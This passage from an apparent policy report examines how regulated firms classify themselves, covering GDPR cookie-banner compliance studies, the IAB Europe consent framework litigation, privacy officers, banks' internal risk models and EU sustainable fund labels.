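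National totals of breach reports are a rough clue to how firms judged risk. Dutch organisations have reported far more breaches per head than Italian ones, although they probably do not lose data that much more often. The Netherlands introduced a reporting duty in 2016, before the GDPR applied, so Dutch firms had more practice and perhaps a lower threshold for reporting a risk.

### What researchers found behind the banners

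Most websites ask for consent through a banner, which many buy from a *consent-management platform*, a company that also records visitors' answers. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how well banners met these conditions. In September 2019 they scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and analysed 680 that used one of the five most common platforms. They checked three things that a computer can measure:

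- whether visitors had to agree actively, for example by clicking a button
- whether rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything
- whether the site left optional boxes unticked

Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, passed all three tests. About a third treated scrolling, visiting the site or a similar action as agreement. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56% ticked optional boxes in advance. The true compliance rate was probably lower, because the tests did not cover whether the information was clear or the colours misleading.

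In a separate experiment, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them different consent banners. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent to tracking by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reason for it is fairly clear, because participants never went beyond the first page in 93% of cases.

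This gives site owners a strong financial reason to leave the button out. The chance that an inspector would reject the firm's reading (q in the earlier model) is high, because regulators have repeatedly said that refusing must be as easy as accepting. But the chance of an inspection (p) is tiny for an ordinary site. Researchers who searched a database of national GDPR decisions for a 2026 study found only 287 cases that mentioned cookies.

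Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, studied the consent signals that cookie banners send to advertisers. They found 1,426 European sites using the advertising industry's common format for these signals, and on 141 of them the banner recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. They tested 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54%. Of the 508 sites that let visitors refuse, 27 recorded consent after a refusal.

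Later researchers checked the actual cookies. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) examined 29,398 sites and found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of them. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) covered 97,000 sites popular in the EU. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) covered 1,793 popular sites, visited from eight places, including Ireland. The table compares what these studies found when visitors refused cookies.

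| Study | What the researchers checked | Sites that ignored a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues | Whether the banner recorded a "yes" | 5% of 508 sites |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Whether the site set cookies for a refused purpose | 66% of 9,446 sites using the platform Cookiebot |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | Whether the site probably collected data anyway | 65% of sites that offered a refusal |
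| Tang and colleagues | Whether the site used any refused cookie, seen from Ireland | 86% of sites |

The 5% and 86% figures measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that websites became so much worse. A banner can correctly record a "no" while other code on the page sets the advertising cookie anyway. Matte and colleagues would have counted that site as respecting the refusal, and the later researchers would not. Anyone who audited only the banners' records would have reached a much more favorable conclusion than someone who checked the browser.

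Cookie banner design has improved. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share with a reject option rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024. This measure is generous because it counts reject options even if they were several clicks away. The archives also missed about half of the banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

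Other website consent forms had similar problems. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) reports violations in more than 90% of about 3,600 forms, including pre-selected options and missing information about how to withdraw consent.

### Cookies with the wrong label

Websites classify their own cookies, and visitors cannot refuse those labelled "necessary". This self-classification is easier to study than most because the same cookies appear on thousands of sites, so researchers can compare how those sites label them.

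Bollinger and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. They started with Google Analytics, a service that counts and tracks visitors using cookies with well-known names and purposes. About 8.2% of sites gave at least one of these cookies the wrong purpose, and 2.7% called one necessary. The researchers also found that 30.9% of sites gave at least one cookie a different purpose from the one that at least two-thirds of sites gave it. Across all the checks, 36.4% of sites seemed to have at least one wrong label.

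Most of that figure depends on comparing each site's label with the majority's, which can be wrong in both directions. A site that disagrees with the others may know its own cookie better, and if most sites mislabel a cookie, the check accepts their label as correct. An authority that judged a firm's classification by what other firms do would be open to the same errors, which is how legal endogeneity would affect enforcement.

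Other sites contradict their own cookie classifications. Tang and colleagues found that cambridge.org listed one Google Analytics cookie both as a necessary cookie, which was always on, and as a performance cookie, which visitors could refuse. On almost 10% of the sites they studied, visitors could not switch off cookies that the site itself had classified as non-necessary.

### Deliberate choice, mistake or vendor's default

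Some firms probably mislabel cookies on purpose. The law firm Perkins Coie describes an allegation by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, that companies call non-essential cookies essential to get around the consent rule. The 2.7% of sites that called a Google Analytics cookie necessary are the most suspicious group. The platforms that Bollinger and colleagues studied scan a customer's site and suggest a purpose for each cookie they recognise. They should recognise one of the most common cookies on the web, so someone may have overruled the suggestion. But that person may have thought the company needed its visitor statistics, which is a natural misreading of "necessary".

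Neglect explains many more of the errors. Bollinger and colleagues found that 82.5% of sites had cookies the banner did not list, and 25.4% had cookies with no assigned purpose. They think the usual cause was site owners' carelessness or ignorance of the law. A developer might add a YouTube video a month after the platform scanned the site, and nobody would rescan it. Tang and colleagues found that scans can also miss cookies that load only in particular circumstances, so even a careful owner may have an incomplete list.

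Vendors' designs and defaults matter too. In Matte and colleagues' study, 37 of 50 sites using the platform OneTrust recorded consent before the visitor chose, compared with 6 of 174 using Quantcast. Such a large gap among sites under the same law is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nouwens and colleagues noticed that some platforms' set-up software let customers treat scrolling or browsing as consent, even after customers had asked it to detect visitors from the EU. A small business could easily assume that an option the software offered was lawful.

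But sites using the same platform often behaved differently, so vendors did not decide everything. Quantcast's customers still pre-selected options on 38% of the sites where refusal was possible. Matte et al. and Tang et al. both conclude that platforms and site owners share responsibility.

Site owners can also control tracking when the law gives them a reason to. Tang and colleagues found that the same sites set about 9 cookies from outside companies for a visitor in Ireland and 29 for one in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law. Platforms let customers vary the banner by location, including whether it shows a reject button. Using this feature is not unlawful in itself, but it shows that many firms adjust the banner to the legal risk in each place.

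Counting the labelling errors that lose the firm data could help separate careless mistakes from deliberate ones. Careless people should sometimes label a shopping-basket cookie as advertising and lose it whenever a visitor refuses. If nearly all the wrong labels allow more tracking, carelessness alone is a poor explanation, though owners may notice and correct only the errors that hurt them.

### How consent software spread one reading of the law

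In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, a trade association for online advertising called IAB Europe published its Transparency and Consent Framework. It offered the framework as a way to help the industry "interpret and comply with" European privacy rules. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), a study of cookie banners, notes that this supposedly compliant solution came from the group that represents advertisers. It works as follows:

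1. An advertising company registers with IAB Europe and states which standard purposes it uses data for.
2. A website installs a consent platform that has joined the framework, and the platform shows visitors those purposes.
3. The platform turns each visitor's choices into a short code, now called the TC String, which records the purposes and companies the visitor accepted.
4. Advertising companies on the page read the code and act on it.

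By October 2019, 550 advertising companies and 117 platforms had registered. Their lawyers no longer had to decide separately what a "specific" purpose was, because the framework supplied a list. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reports that the list had five purposes at first and now has eleven, including measuring advertising performance and creating profiles for personalised advertising. For some purposes, sites can also use the framework to claim legitimate interests instead of asking for consent.

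The framework also led many sites to adopt the same doubtful interpretation of "informed" consent. Among sites in Nouwens and colleagues' sample that listed their outside companies, the typical site named 315. Reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour on average, not counting the companies' own privacy policies. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already criticised the framework's purposes as vague in a 2018 decision against an advertising company, Vectaury.

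The code is weak evidence that a visitor consented. Matte and colleagues found that it contains no cryptographic proof of which platform created it or what the visitor chose. On 37 sites, advertisers received codes that named a different platform from the one on the page. An advertiser with a valid-looking code could therefore believe it had consent that the visitor never gave.

Consent platforms then spread common practices to ordinary sites, much as an AI classification tool spreads its designers' interpretation of the rules to every user. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of sites using a platform rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024, when three suppliers had about 60% of the market. Developers often keep the default settings when a supplier presents its product as an expert solution. Some suppliers also sell "consent optimisation", which means testing versions of the banner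 to find the one that gets the most people to accept.

This software standardised the vocabulary and the record of consent much more than the buttons on banners. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 49% from OneTrust, 27% of those that sites had built themselves and 13% from a free tool called Cookies Consent. Customers of the bigger suppliers may care more about privacy, so the choice of supplier may not explain these differences. Compliance also rose at a similar pace with and without a platform, so Dimova and colleagues credited site owners with most of the improvement.

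### Where enforcement changed the banners

In May 2021 noyb wrote to more than 500 sites that used OneTrust, threatening formal complaints. By August, 42% of them had corrected their problems. Among the OneTrust sites that Dimova and colleagues tracked, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

France had a similar experience with fines. The CNIL published recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave firms until March 2021 to adapt, but neither step produced a noticeable jump in reject buttons. At the end of 2021 it fined Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and the number of French sites with a reject option rose sharply over the next nine months. Google also changed its banner across the EU. One of the study's authors works at the CNIL, which has an interest in this finding, but the timing of the rise fits the finding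 well.

The comparison between countries is less clear. Compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42), but only 23 countries could be compared. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a reject option in 2024, at 61%, although the researchers list no cookie fines there. Lithuania, with no recorded cases or guidance, had 14%. Countries with active regulators may also have citizens and firms that care more about privacy, which could itself raise compliance.

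Some firms could also fairly say that regulators had confused them. Most authorities want refusing consent to be as easy as giving it, but Italy's guidelines state that a visitor's first action on a site must aim at giving consent and "may never consist in refusing" it. A company with customers in Italy and France would have had trouble designing one banner for both countries.

### The case against IAB Europe's framework

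On 2 February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority, which oversees IAB Europe because the association is based in Brussels, ruled against the framework and fined the association €250,000. It decided that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint *controller*, meaning that it helped decide why and how others used personal data. It also found that the framework lacked a valid legal basis for processing people's preferences.

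IAB Europe argued that it had only written a standard. If that argument had succeeded, responsibility would have stayed with thousands of websites and hundreds of advertisers, each of which could have said it had followed the industry's rules. The Brussels Market Court, part of the city's court of appeal, asked the EU's Court of Justice to settle the underlying questions.

The Court of Justice held in March 2024 that the TC String is personal data where someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that a standard-setting body can be a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps determine how the data is processed. This does not automatically make the body responsible for what advertisers later do with the data.

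The Market Court applied this on 14 May 2025. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also jointly responsible for processing within OpenRTB, the system advertisers use to bid for space on a page while it loads. DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) describes the judgment as largely upholding the authority's findings.

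IAB Europe (2025) also welcomed the ruling, under a headline saying that the court had confirmed the association's "limited role". Both sides had reason to. The association escaped responsibility for the advertising auctions, where companies spread and use most of the data, but it lost the argument that the author of a compliance standard has no responsibility under data protection law. That loss probably matters to other organisations that design such standards. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* points out that the court did not directly address the duties of the other companies in the chain.

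In the American employment cases, judges often accepted an employer's procedure without examining it. Here, an authority and two courts looked closely at the industry's framework and found fault with it. Sites nevertheless collected consent through it throughout the seven years between its launch and the final judgment. IAB Europe revised the framework during that time, and in 2023 it removed legitimate interests as an option for personalised advertising and content, so the judges in 2025 were ruling on an older version.

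### Privacy officers: two accounts from inside firms

The American law professor Ari Waldman argues that privacy law is undergoing legal endogeneity, in which the companies a law regulates shape what it means in practice. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he describes how a company's privacy lead passes duties to colleagues, outside lawyers and software vendors. Each of them turns the duties into something easier to complete, such as a policy, a training session or a filled-in assessment. These records then become symbolic structures that take the place of actual protection.

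His earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), draws on interviews with technologists and lawyers. Many of the engineers thought of privacy narrowly, often as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and it played little part in their design work. Lawyers drafted the notice at the end. A cookie banner on a site that ignores the user's choice would be an example.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. In the United States and Germany, many officers had senior positions, influence over business decisions and staff inside business units. They treated privacy as a matter of customers' expectations and trust, and some helped design products. In France and Spain, where the law then required more filing and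 registration, privacy work was more often a narrow legal task.

These findings can be reconciled because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a reputation for doing the job well, so they learned what strong privacy departments can achieve but not how common such departments are. Waldman spoke to employees lower in the hierarchy, who may never have met the privacy officer. A company could have a respected privacy chief who advises the board and a product team that considers privacy only when the lawyer asks for a notice. Waldman wrote his 2018 article partly to include these lower-level employees, who were missing from earlier work.

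Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman mainly about what firms do with discretion. Bamberger and Mulligan think broad duties, such as the American ban on unfair and deceptive practices, can push a firm to do more than a detailed rule would, because a privacy officer can tell the board that nobody knows exactly where the line is and that crossing it would be expensive. This works only if the regulator is active and the public learns about failures, for instance through breach disclosure laws. Waldman thinks the people who interpret broad duties inside companies mostly serve the company and will settle on whatever it finds easiest to document.

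Bamberger warned in 2010 that compliance software hides legal choices, so he and Waldman both distrust automated paperwork. Both would also expect weak results where firms face no outside pressure. They differ on whether a capable privacy officer with an open-ended duty is a good substitute for a precise rule.

The cookie studies test this only in part, because no one has matched the banners to the kind of privacy officer each firm had. The rule that improved French banners after 2021 was quite precise. It required that refusing cookies be as easy as accepting them, and firms responded when the CNIL fined well-known companies for breaking it. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's emphasis on an active regulator more than their preference for open-ended duties. It also supports Waldman's suspicion that many firms would otherwise have kept banners that only appeared to obtain consent.

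## What happened when banks and investment funds classified themselves

Researchers could compare a website's cookie labels with what the site stored in a visitor's browser. Banks' risk estimates can be checked in a similar way, with far more money at stake. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and those estimates help determine how much of their funding must come from shareholders. Later defaults and trading losses show whether the estimates were too low. The classifications of EU investment funds are harder to check, because managers placed their own funds in legal categories that had no agreed test.

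### Risk weights and internal models

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and borrowing, which it must repay, and partly with *capital*, which is mostly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Banks usually prefer to hold less, because the same profit then gives each shareholder a higher return. Regulators therefore set a minimum, which for a loan is basically

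capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure.

The exposure is the amount the bank has at stake, and the risk weight adjusts it for how risky the loan is. A bank with €100 million of company loans at a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. At a weight of 50% it needs €4 million. (Regulators add further buffers, which this example leaves out.)

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, set the risk weights itself in its first agreement, in 1988, and gave every ordinary company loan a weight of 100%. Its 2004 revision, Basel II, let banks use their own models if a supervisor approved them. For each loan, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. A Basel formula turns these estimates into a risk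 weight that also allows for unusually bad years.

The probability of default has a large effect on a loan's risk weight. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calculated weights for a typical three-year loan on which the bank would lose 35% in a default. The first two rows of the table use their figures, and the last applies the same formula to a safer borrower.

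| Bank's estimate of the yearly probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for €100 million of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 90% | €7.2 million |
| 0.8% | 75% | €6 million |
| About 0.3% | 50% | €4 million |

An outsider would struggle to say which estimate was right. If the bank had 200 such borrowers, it would expect between one and two defaults a year at 0.8%, and fewer than one at 0.3%. A year with a single default would fit either estimate, so a supervisor might need a decade of data to tell them apart. During that time the bank would have held €2 million less capital for every €100 million it had lent.

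### The case for trusting banks' estimates

Flat weights had a serious fault, which was that they discouraged safe lending. A €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether it went to a very safe company at 3% interest or a shaky one at 6%, so the safe loan was less attractive to shareholders. Under models, safe loans need less capital, so banks have less reason to avoid them. The Cato Institute's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, in which the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig summarize their own research, accepts this as the purpose of the reform, although the research is critical of the result.

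Banks also know more about their borrowers than a regulator does. A bank that has handled a family firm's accounts for twenty years has seen how the firm behaves in a recession. The argument for letting AI providers classify their own systems is similar, but bank models had a stronger safeguard, because a supervisor had to approve each one before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement.

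Banks can also disagree in good faith about the same borrower. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared the risk estimates that nine large American banks made for the same loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace such differences to banks' credit models, private information and incentives. They found that loans on which lenders disagreed more carried higher interest, so at least some of the disagreement seems to reflect real uncertainty.

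A low estimate alone is therefore weak evidence that a firm acted strategically. Researchers have to show that estimates are low where a low estimate benefits the firm, and that honest error or a different opinion would not produce the same pattern. Three studies do this in different ways.

### German companies with loans under both sets of rules

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Banks could keep the standard risk weights or apply to use their own models. Those that chose models moved their loans over in stages, as the supervisor approved each portfolio. For several years, a German company could therefore have one loan with a capital requirement based on a model and another that still had a standard weight.

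This let Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compare the two kinds of loan in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using records from Germany's central bank. For loans to the same company in the same year, banks reported lower probabilities of default on the modelled loans. Differences in industry or the state of the economy therefore could not explain the gap.

The researchers then checked the estimates against what happened. Companies defaulted more often on the modelled loans, and banks lost more money on them. In a 2014 draft, Behn and colleagues estimated that the default rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. In the table above, a bank that reported 0.8% when the true rate was 1.5% would hold €6 million instead of €7.2 million.

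Interest rates are the best evidence of what the banks believed. Banks charged more on the modelled loans than on the others, although their models rated the modelled loans safer. According to the Cato Institute summary, this suggests that the banks knew the loans were risky. A bank that had honestly misjudged the borrowers should have charged them lower rates.

A bank could have poor risk models and sensible loan prices without anyone intending it, because the staff who build the models are often not the staff who negotiate the loans. But the pattern held every year until the data ended in 2012, so early problems with the models are an unlikely explanation. The 2022 article also reports that underreporting was more pronounced at banks that stood to gain more from it, which bad statistics alone wouldn't produce.

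The change also gave larger banks a competitive advantage. Smaller banks could not afford to build models and get them approved, so only larger banks adopted them. The larger banks' capital requirements fell, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard weights.

### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates that different banks reported for the same borrower at the same time. They used data that American regulators collect on *syndicated loans*, which are large loans shared by several banks. From 2009, the biggest banks had to report their own risk estimates for these loans every quarter. The study covered 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities between 2010 and 2013.

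For each loan, the researchers measured how far each bank's estimated probability of default was from the median. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Some banks could simply be more cautious than others, so the researchers checked whether the low estimates were related to banks' Tier 1 ratios. This ratio is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (its exposures multiplied by their risk weights). Supervisors watch it closely, and a bank can raise it by reporting lower risk.

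Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated probability of default tended to be 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the default estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by up to one percentage point. The researchers estimate that this gap could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by about a third.

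Perhaps banks that are comfortable with risk hold less capital and also take a rosier view of borrowers. Plosser and Santos tested this in several ways:

- They compared each bank with itself over time. The same bank reported lower risk when its own ratio was lower, which a fixed temperament would not explain.
- They separated public companies from private ones. The link was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know little and a bank has more room to choose its number.
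- They looked at where a low estimate saves the most capital. The link was stronger for large loans and for money that borrowers had already drawn.
- They compared the estimates with the interest rates that banks set. Estimates from banks with little capital explained those rates less well, so these banks seem to have used information in pricing that they left out of their reports.

Each test result could be explained in another way, but a single alternative explanation would have to account for all of them. The later journal version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos), keeps the main findings.

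The study shows which banks were low relative to their peers but not which were wrong, because the median reflects only the other banks' estimates. Some banks were also in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital, though they had reason to settle early on methods that would later suit them. Low-capital banks did not report smaller expected losses after a default. The researchers suggest that a bank has more freedom in choosing data for the probability of default, and that cutting this probability from 1.5% to 0.5% attracts less notice than cutting the expected loss after a default from 36% to 12%, which has a similar effect.

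Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators check banks' estimates by comparing them with one another, banks might report what they expect other banks to report, regardless of what they think of the borrower. A group of banks could also drift towards low estimates together, as with the majority's cookie labels, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

### Trading losses when capital was low

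Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied the shares, bonds and currencies that banks trade, where risk estimates can be checked against actual gains or losses within a day. A bank estimates its *value-at-risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If it reports $100 million and loses $120 million the next day, it has had a *breach*. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a larger value-at-risk.

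Regulators multiply the reported figure to set the capital requirement, and raise the multiplier if a bank has too many breaches. Four or fewer in a year leave it at 3, and ten or more raise it to 4. An example shows why this penalty may not deter a bank that is short of capital:

1. The bank's true one-day figure is $100 million. Regulators scale it to a ten-day period by multiplying by √10, which gives $316 million, and then by 3. An honest bank needs about $949 million of capital.
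2. The bank reports $80 million. It needs only $759 million, so it saves $190 million immediately.
3. If its profits and losses follow a normal bell curve, losses now exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days, or roughly eight times a year.
4. Under the Basel scale, eight breaches raise the multiplier to 3.75. The requirement rises to $949 million, exactly what honesty would have cost.

The bank has avoided raising $190 million at a bad moment and now pays the ordinary price. The scale ends the saving but does not recover what the bank already gained. A supervisor could do more, such as ordering the bank to fix its model, but that also takes time.

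Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by 16 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to what accurate models would give, but the rate varied widely over time. It was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, and then fell to 0.15.

Most of that rise could be honest error, since hardly anyone's model predicted the crisis. The researchers therefore compared banks within the same quarter, when all faced the same markets, and compared each bank with its own average to allow for differences in skill. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized movement in this sample), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number.

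A bank might also lose capital and control of its models at the same time, for instance because it was badly prepared for the crisis. Comparing banks on either side of the threshold for the higher multiplier helps separate this explanation from deliberate underreporting. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny. A bank with five already faces much of those penalties, so it loses less by underreporting again. Banks just above and just below the threshold should have models of almost the same quality, yet those just above it had nearly five times as many breaches in the next quarter.

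The researchers also suggest how banks did it. Value-at-risk depends heavily on how much prices have moved in the past, so it should rise after a turbulent period, but it rose less when banks had little equity. A bank could get this result by giving more weight to calmer years, a choice reasonable modellers disagree about, without entering any false figures.

From 2002 to 2006 the banks had far fewer breaches than an accurate model would give, so their reports were too cautious on average. A supervisor testing the models in 2006 would have had no reason for concern. Banks underreported risk when they were short of capital, and this link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

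### Checking the models and limiting the discount

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, carried out a large review of banks' models. Inspectors visited banks to check whether the models' data and methods met legal requirements. The ECB ordered corrections where they did not, which raised the banks' risk-weighted assets overall. Such a review corrects mistakes that a specialist can identify, such as leaving bad years out of the data. It is less effective where several methods are defensible and the bank has picked the one that suits it. It also needs many skilled inspectors and must be repeated when banks change their models.

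Under the Basel Committee's *output floor*, agreed in 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights. It must use the modelled total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher, so the rule works without anyone having to decide whether a model is right.

In the opening example, €100 million of loans needs €8 million of capital under the standard weight and €4 million under the model. The floor applies to the whole bank, so if the bank's other loans look the same, the floor raises the requirement for these loans to about €5.8 million. The table compares three banks, each with €100 million of loans that have a standard weight of 100%.

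| The bank's models say | Capital under the models | Capital with a 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| All the loans have a 50% weight | €4 million | €5.8 million |
| Half have a 50% weight and half 100% | €6 million | €6 million |
| All the loans have a 20% weight | €1.6 million | €5.8 million |

The second bank can still halve the weight on half of its loans, because its total stays above the floor. The third bank shows what the floor costs. If its borrowers really are that safe, it needs as much capital as the first bank, and it has a reason to swap some of them for riskier ones that pay more interest. This partly restores the fault that led the Basel Committee to allow models. But once a bank has reached the floor, lowering its estimates further saves it nothing. In the earlier model of incentives, the floor limits the compliance cost C that a firm can avoid, however unlikely an inspector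 is to object. (Whether AI rules could use a similar limit is a separate question.)

The EU's 2024 banking law raises the floor gradually, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. At the current 55%, the first bank in the table needs €4.4 million, so the floor takes back only a tenth of the €4 million the bank saved by using its model.

The United States is moving away from these models. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital under both the standard weights and the model-based approach, and the stricter result applies. According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace both calculations with a single "expanded risk-based approach" that uses standardised methods instead of the banks' models. Loans would then have no modelled weights for a floor to limit. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*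 (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly but had given no date.

Although the use of models would end, the Federal Reserve (2026) expected the March proposals to reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones. Smaller banks could also opt into the approach designed for the largest ones, which might lower their requirements but add complexity, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). Presumably, most banks that opt in will be those whose requirements would be lower under that approach. None of them would need to misstate anything, but total capital in the system could still fall by more than if regulators assigned the approach.

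### Funds that chose their own shade of green

Banks wanted a low number. European fund managers wanted a high category, because customers liked it. The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has applied since March 2021 and makes managers explain how their funds deal with environmental and social matters. What a manager has to publish depends on the article of the law that covers the fund:

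- Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics.
- Article 9 covers funds that have sustainable investment as their objective.
- Article 6 sets basic disclosures for all funds, including those that make no such claim.

The legislators designed these as disclosure duties. A fund that made a bigger claim had to support it with more information. The manager decided which article applied. The law did not say how green a fund had to be. It defined a sustainable investment as one that contributes to an environmental or social objective, does no significant harm to other such objectives, and goes into well-governed companies, but it gave no threshold for any of these criteria.

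Suppose every company in a fund earns 30% of its revenue from qualifying activities such as making wind turbines. One manager counts a whole company as sustainable if more than 25% of its revenue qualifies, and reports that the fund is 100% sustainable. Another counts only the qualifying revenue and reports 30% for the same fund. Both could disclose their methods accurately.

Investors and the firms that sell funds needed a simple way to compare thousands of products, so they used the article numbers. They began to call Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green", and many treated the numbers as marks of quality. Managers advertised their funds' classifications. A fund that stayed under Article 6 began to look as if it had failed a test, although no such test existed. Within about two years, the industry was using the legislators' list of disclosure duties as a labelling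 scheme.

In 2021, the European Commission began to clarify the law, telling supervisors that an Article 9 fund should invest only in sustainable investments, apart from such things as cash and hedging. From January 2023, more detailed rules would require managers to publish how much of each fund met the definition. In the last months of 2022, managers moved several hundred funds from Article 9 down to Article 8, which they could do without changing the funds' investments. Europe's largest fund companies ran some of these funds.

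Some managers had surely exaggerated how green their funds were, but the law could also be read in more than one way, and a cautious lawyer could recommend a downgrade even for a fund that was perfectly green. In April 2023 the Commission said, in answer to further questions, that the law set no minimum requirements for a sustainable investment. Managers had to make their own assessment and disclose how they did it. Some of the downgraded funds could therefore have kept their original classification.

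In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the improvised labels with official categories. Investment Week's *‘Clear categorisation system’ hailed as EU agrees on provisional SFDR changes* (2026) lists them as Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics (environmental, social and governance). At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to follow its stated strategy, and the fund could not invest in certain harmful activities. Managers would still classify their own funds, but the funds would have to meet these criteria.

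Parliament and the Council reached a provisional political agreement on 19 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Both still have to adopt it formally. Until the new rules apply, managers continue to use Articles 8 and 9.

### New criteria and a new boundary

Formal criteria have the same problem that McBarnet found with precise rules in accounting and tax. In September 2026 Eurosif (2026), an association that promotes sustainable finance, criticised the version that Parliament's economic committee had adopted. Under that version, a company still expanding its fossil-fuel business could have qualified for the transition category. It had to put at least 20% of its capital spending into activities on the EU's official list of green activities, and spend more on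 these than on fossil-fuel expansion. It also needed a plan to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought, and had to phase out any coal-fired power.

An oil company that invests €1 billion a year could put €200 million into wind farms, €190 million into new oil fields and €610 million into maintaining its existing fields. If it burned no coal and had a plan to reduce emissions from its own sites, it would meet every condition, although the plan need not cover the oil that its customers burn. If it wanted to spend another €50 million on new fields, it could describe some of that work as maintenance of the old ones.

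Eurosif would judge the company by its whole strategy and where it invests. That would be harder to game, but it would return more discretion to fund managers, whose differing judgements caused the original problem. Eurosif commented on the committee's text before the final negotiations, so its criticism may not apply to the final law.

The committee also seems to have expected firms to invent new informal labels. Its text strengthened the disclaimers for funds that mention ESG information without belonging to a category. It let funds sold only to professional investors opt out of the rules, but barred them from using sustainability terms in their names and marketing. Otherwise, "professional ESG fund" could have become the next unofficial category.

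### Biased numbers and changed categories

Banks kept the meaning of "probability of default" but reported figures that were too low, which researchers could show by comparing the figures with later defaults and trading losses. Fund managers and their customers changed the meaning of "Article 9" from a duty to disclose into a claim of quality. Fund managers had no comparable figure to misreport, so no later event could prove an individual classification wrong.

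The fund case comes close to legal endogeneity, because a meaning that began in the industry is now on its way into legislation. But the change has gone through an open proposal and a year of negotiations, and the regulators' criteria will be stricter than the industry's usage was. The judges Edelman studied adopted employers' procedures with much less scrutiny.

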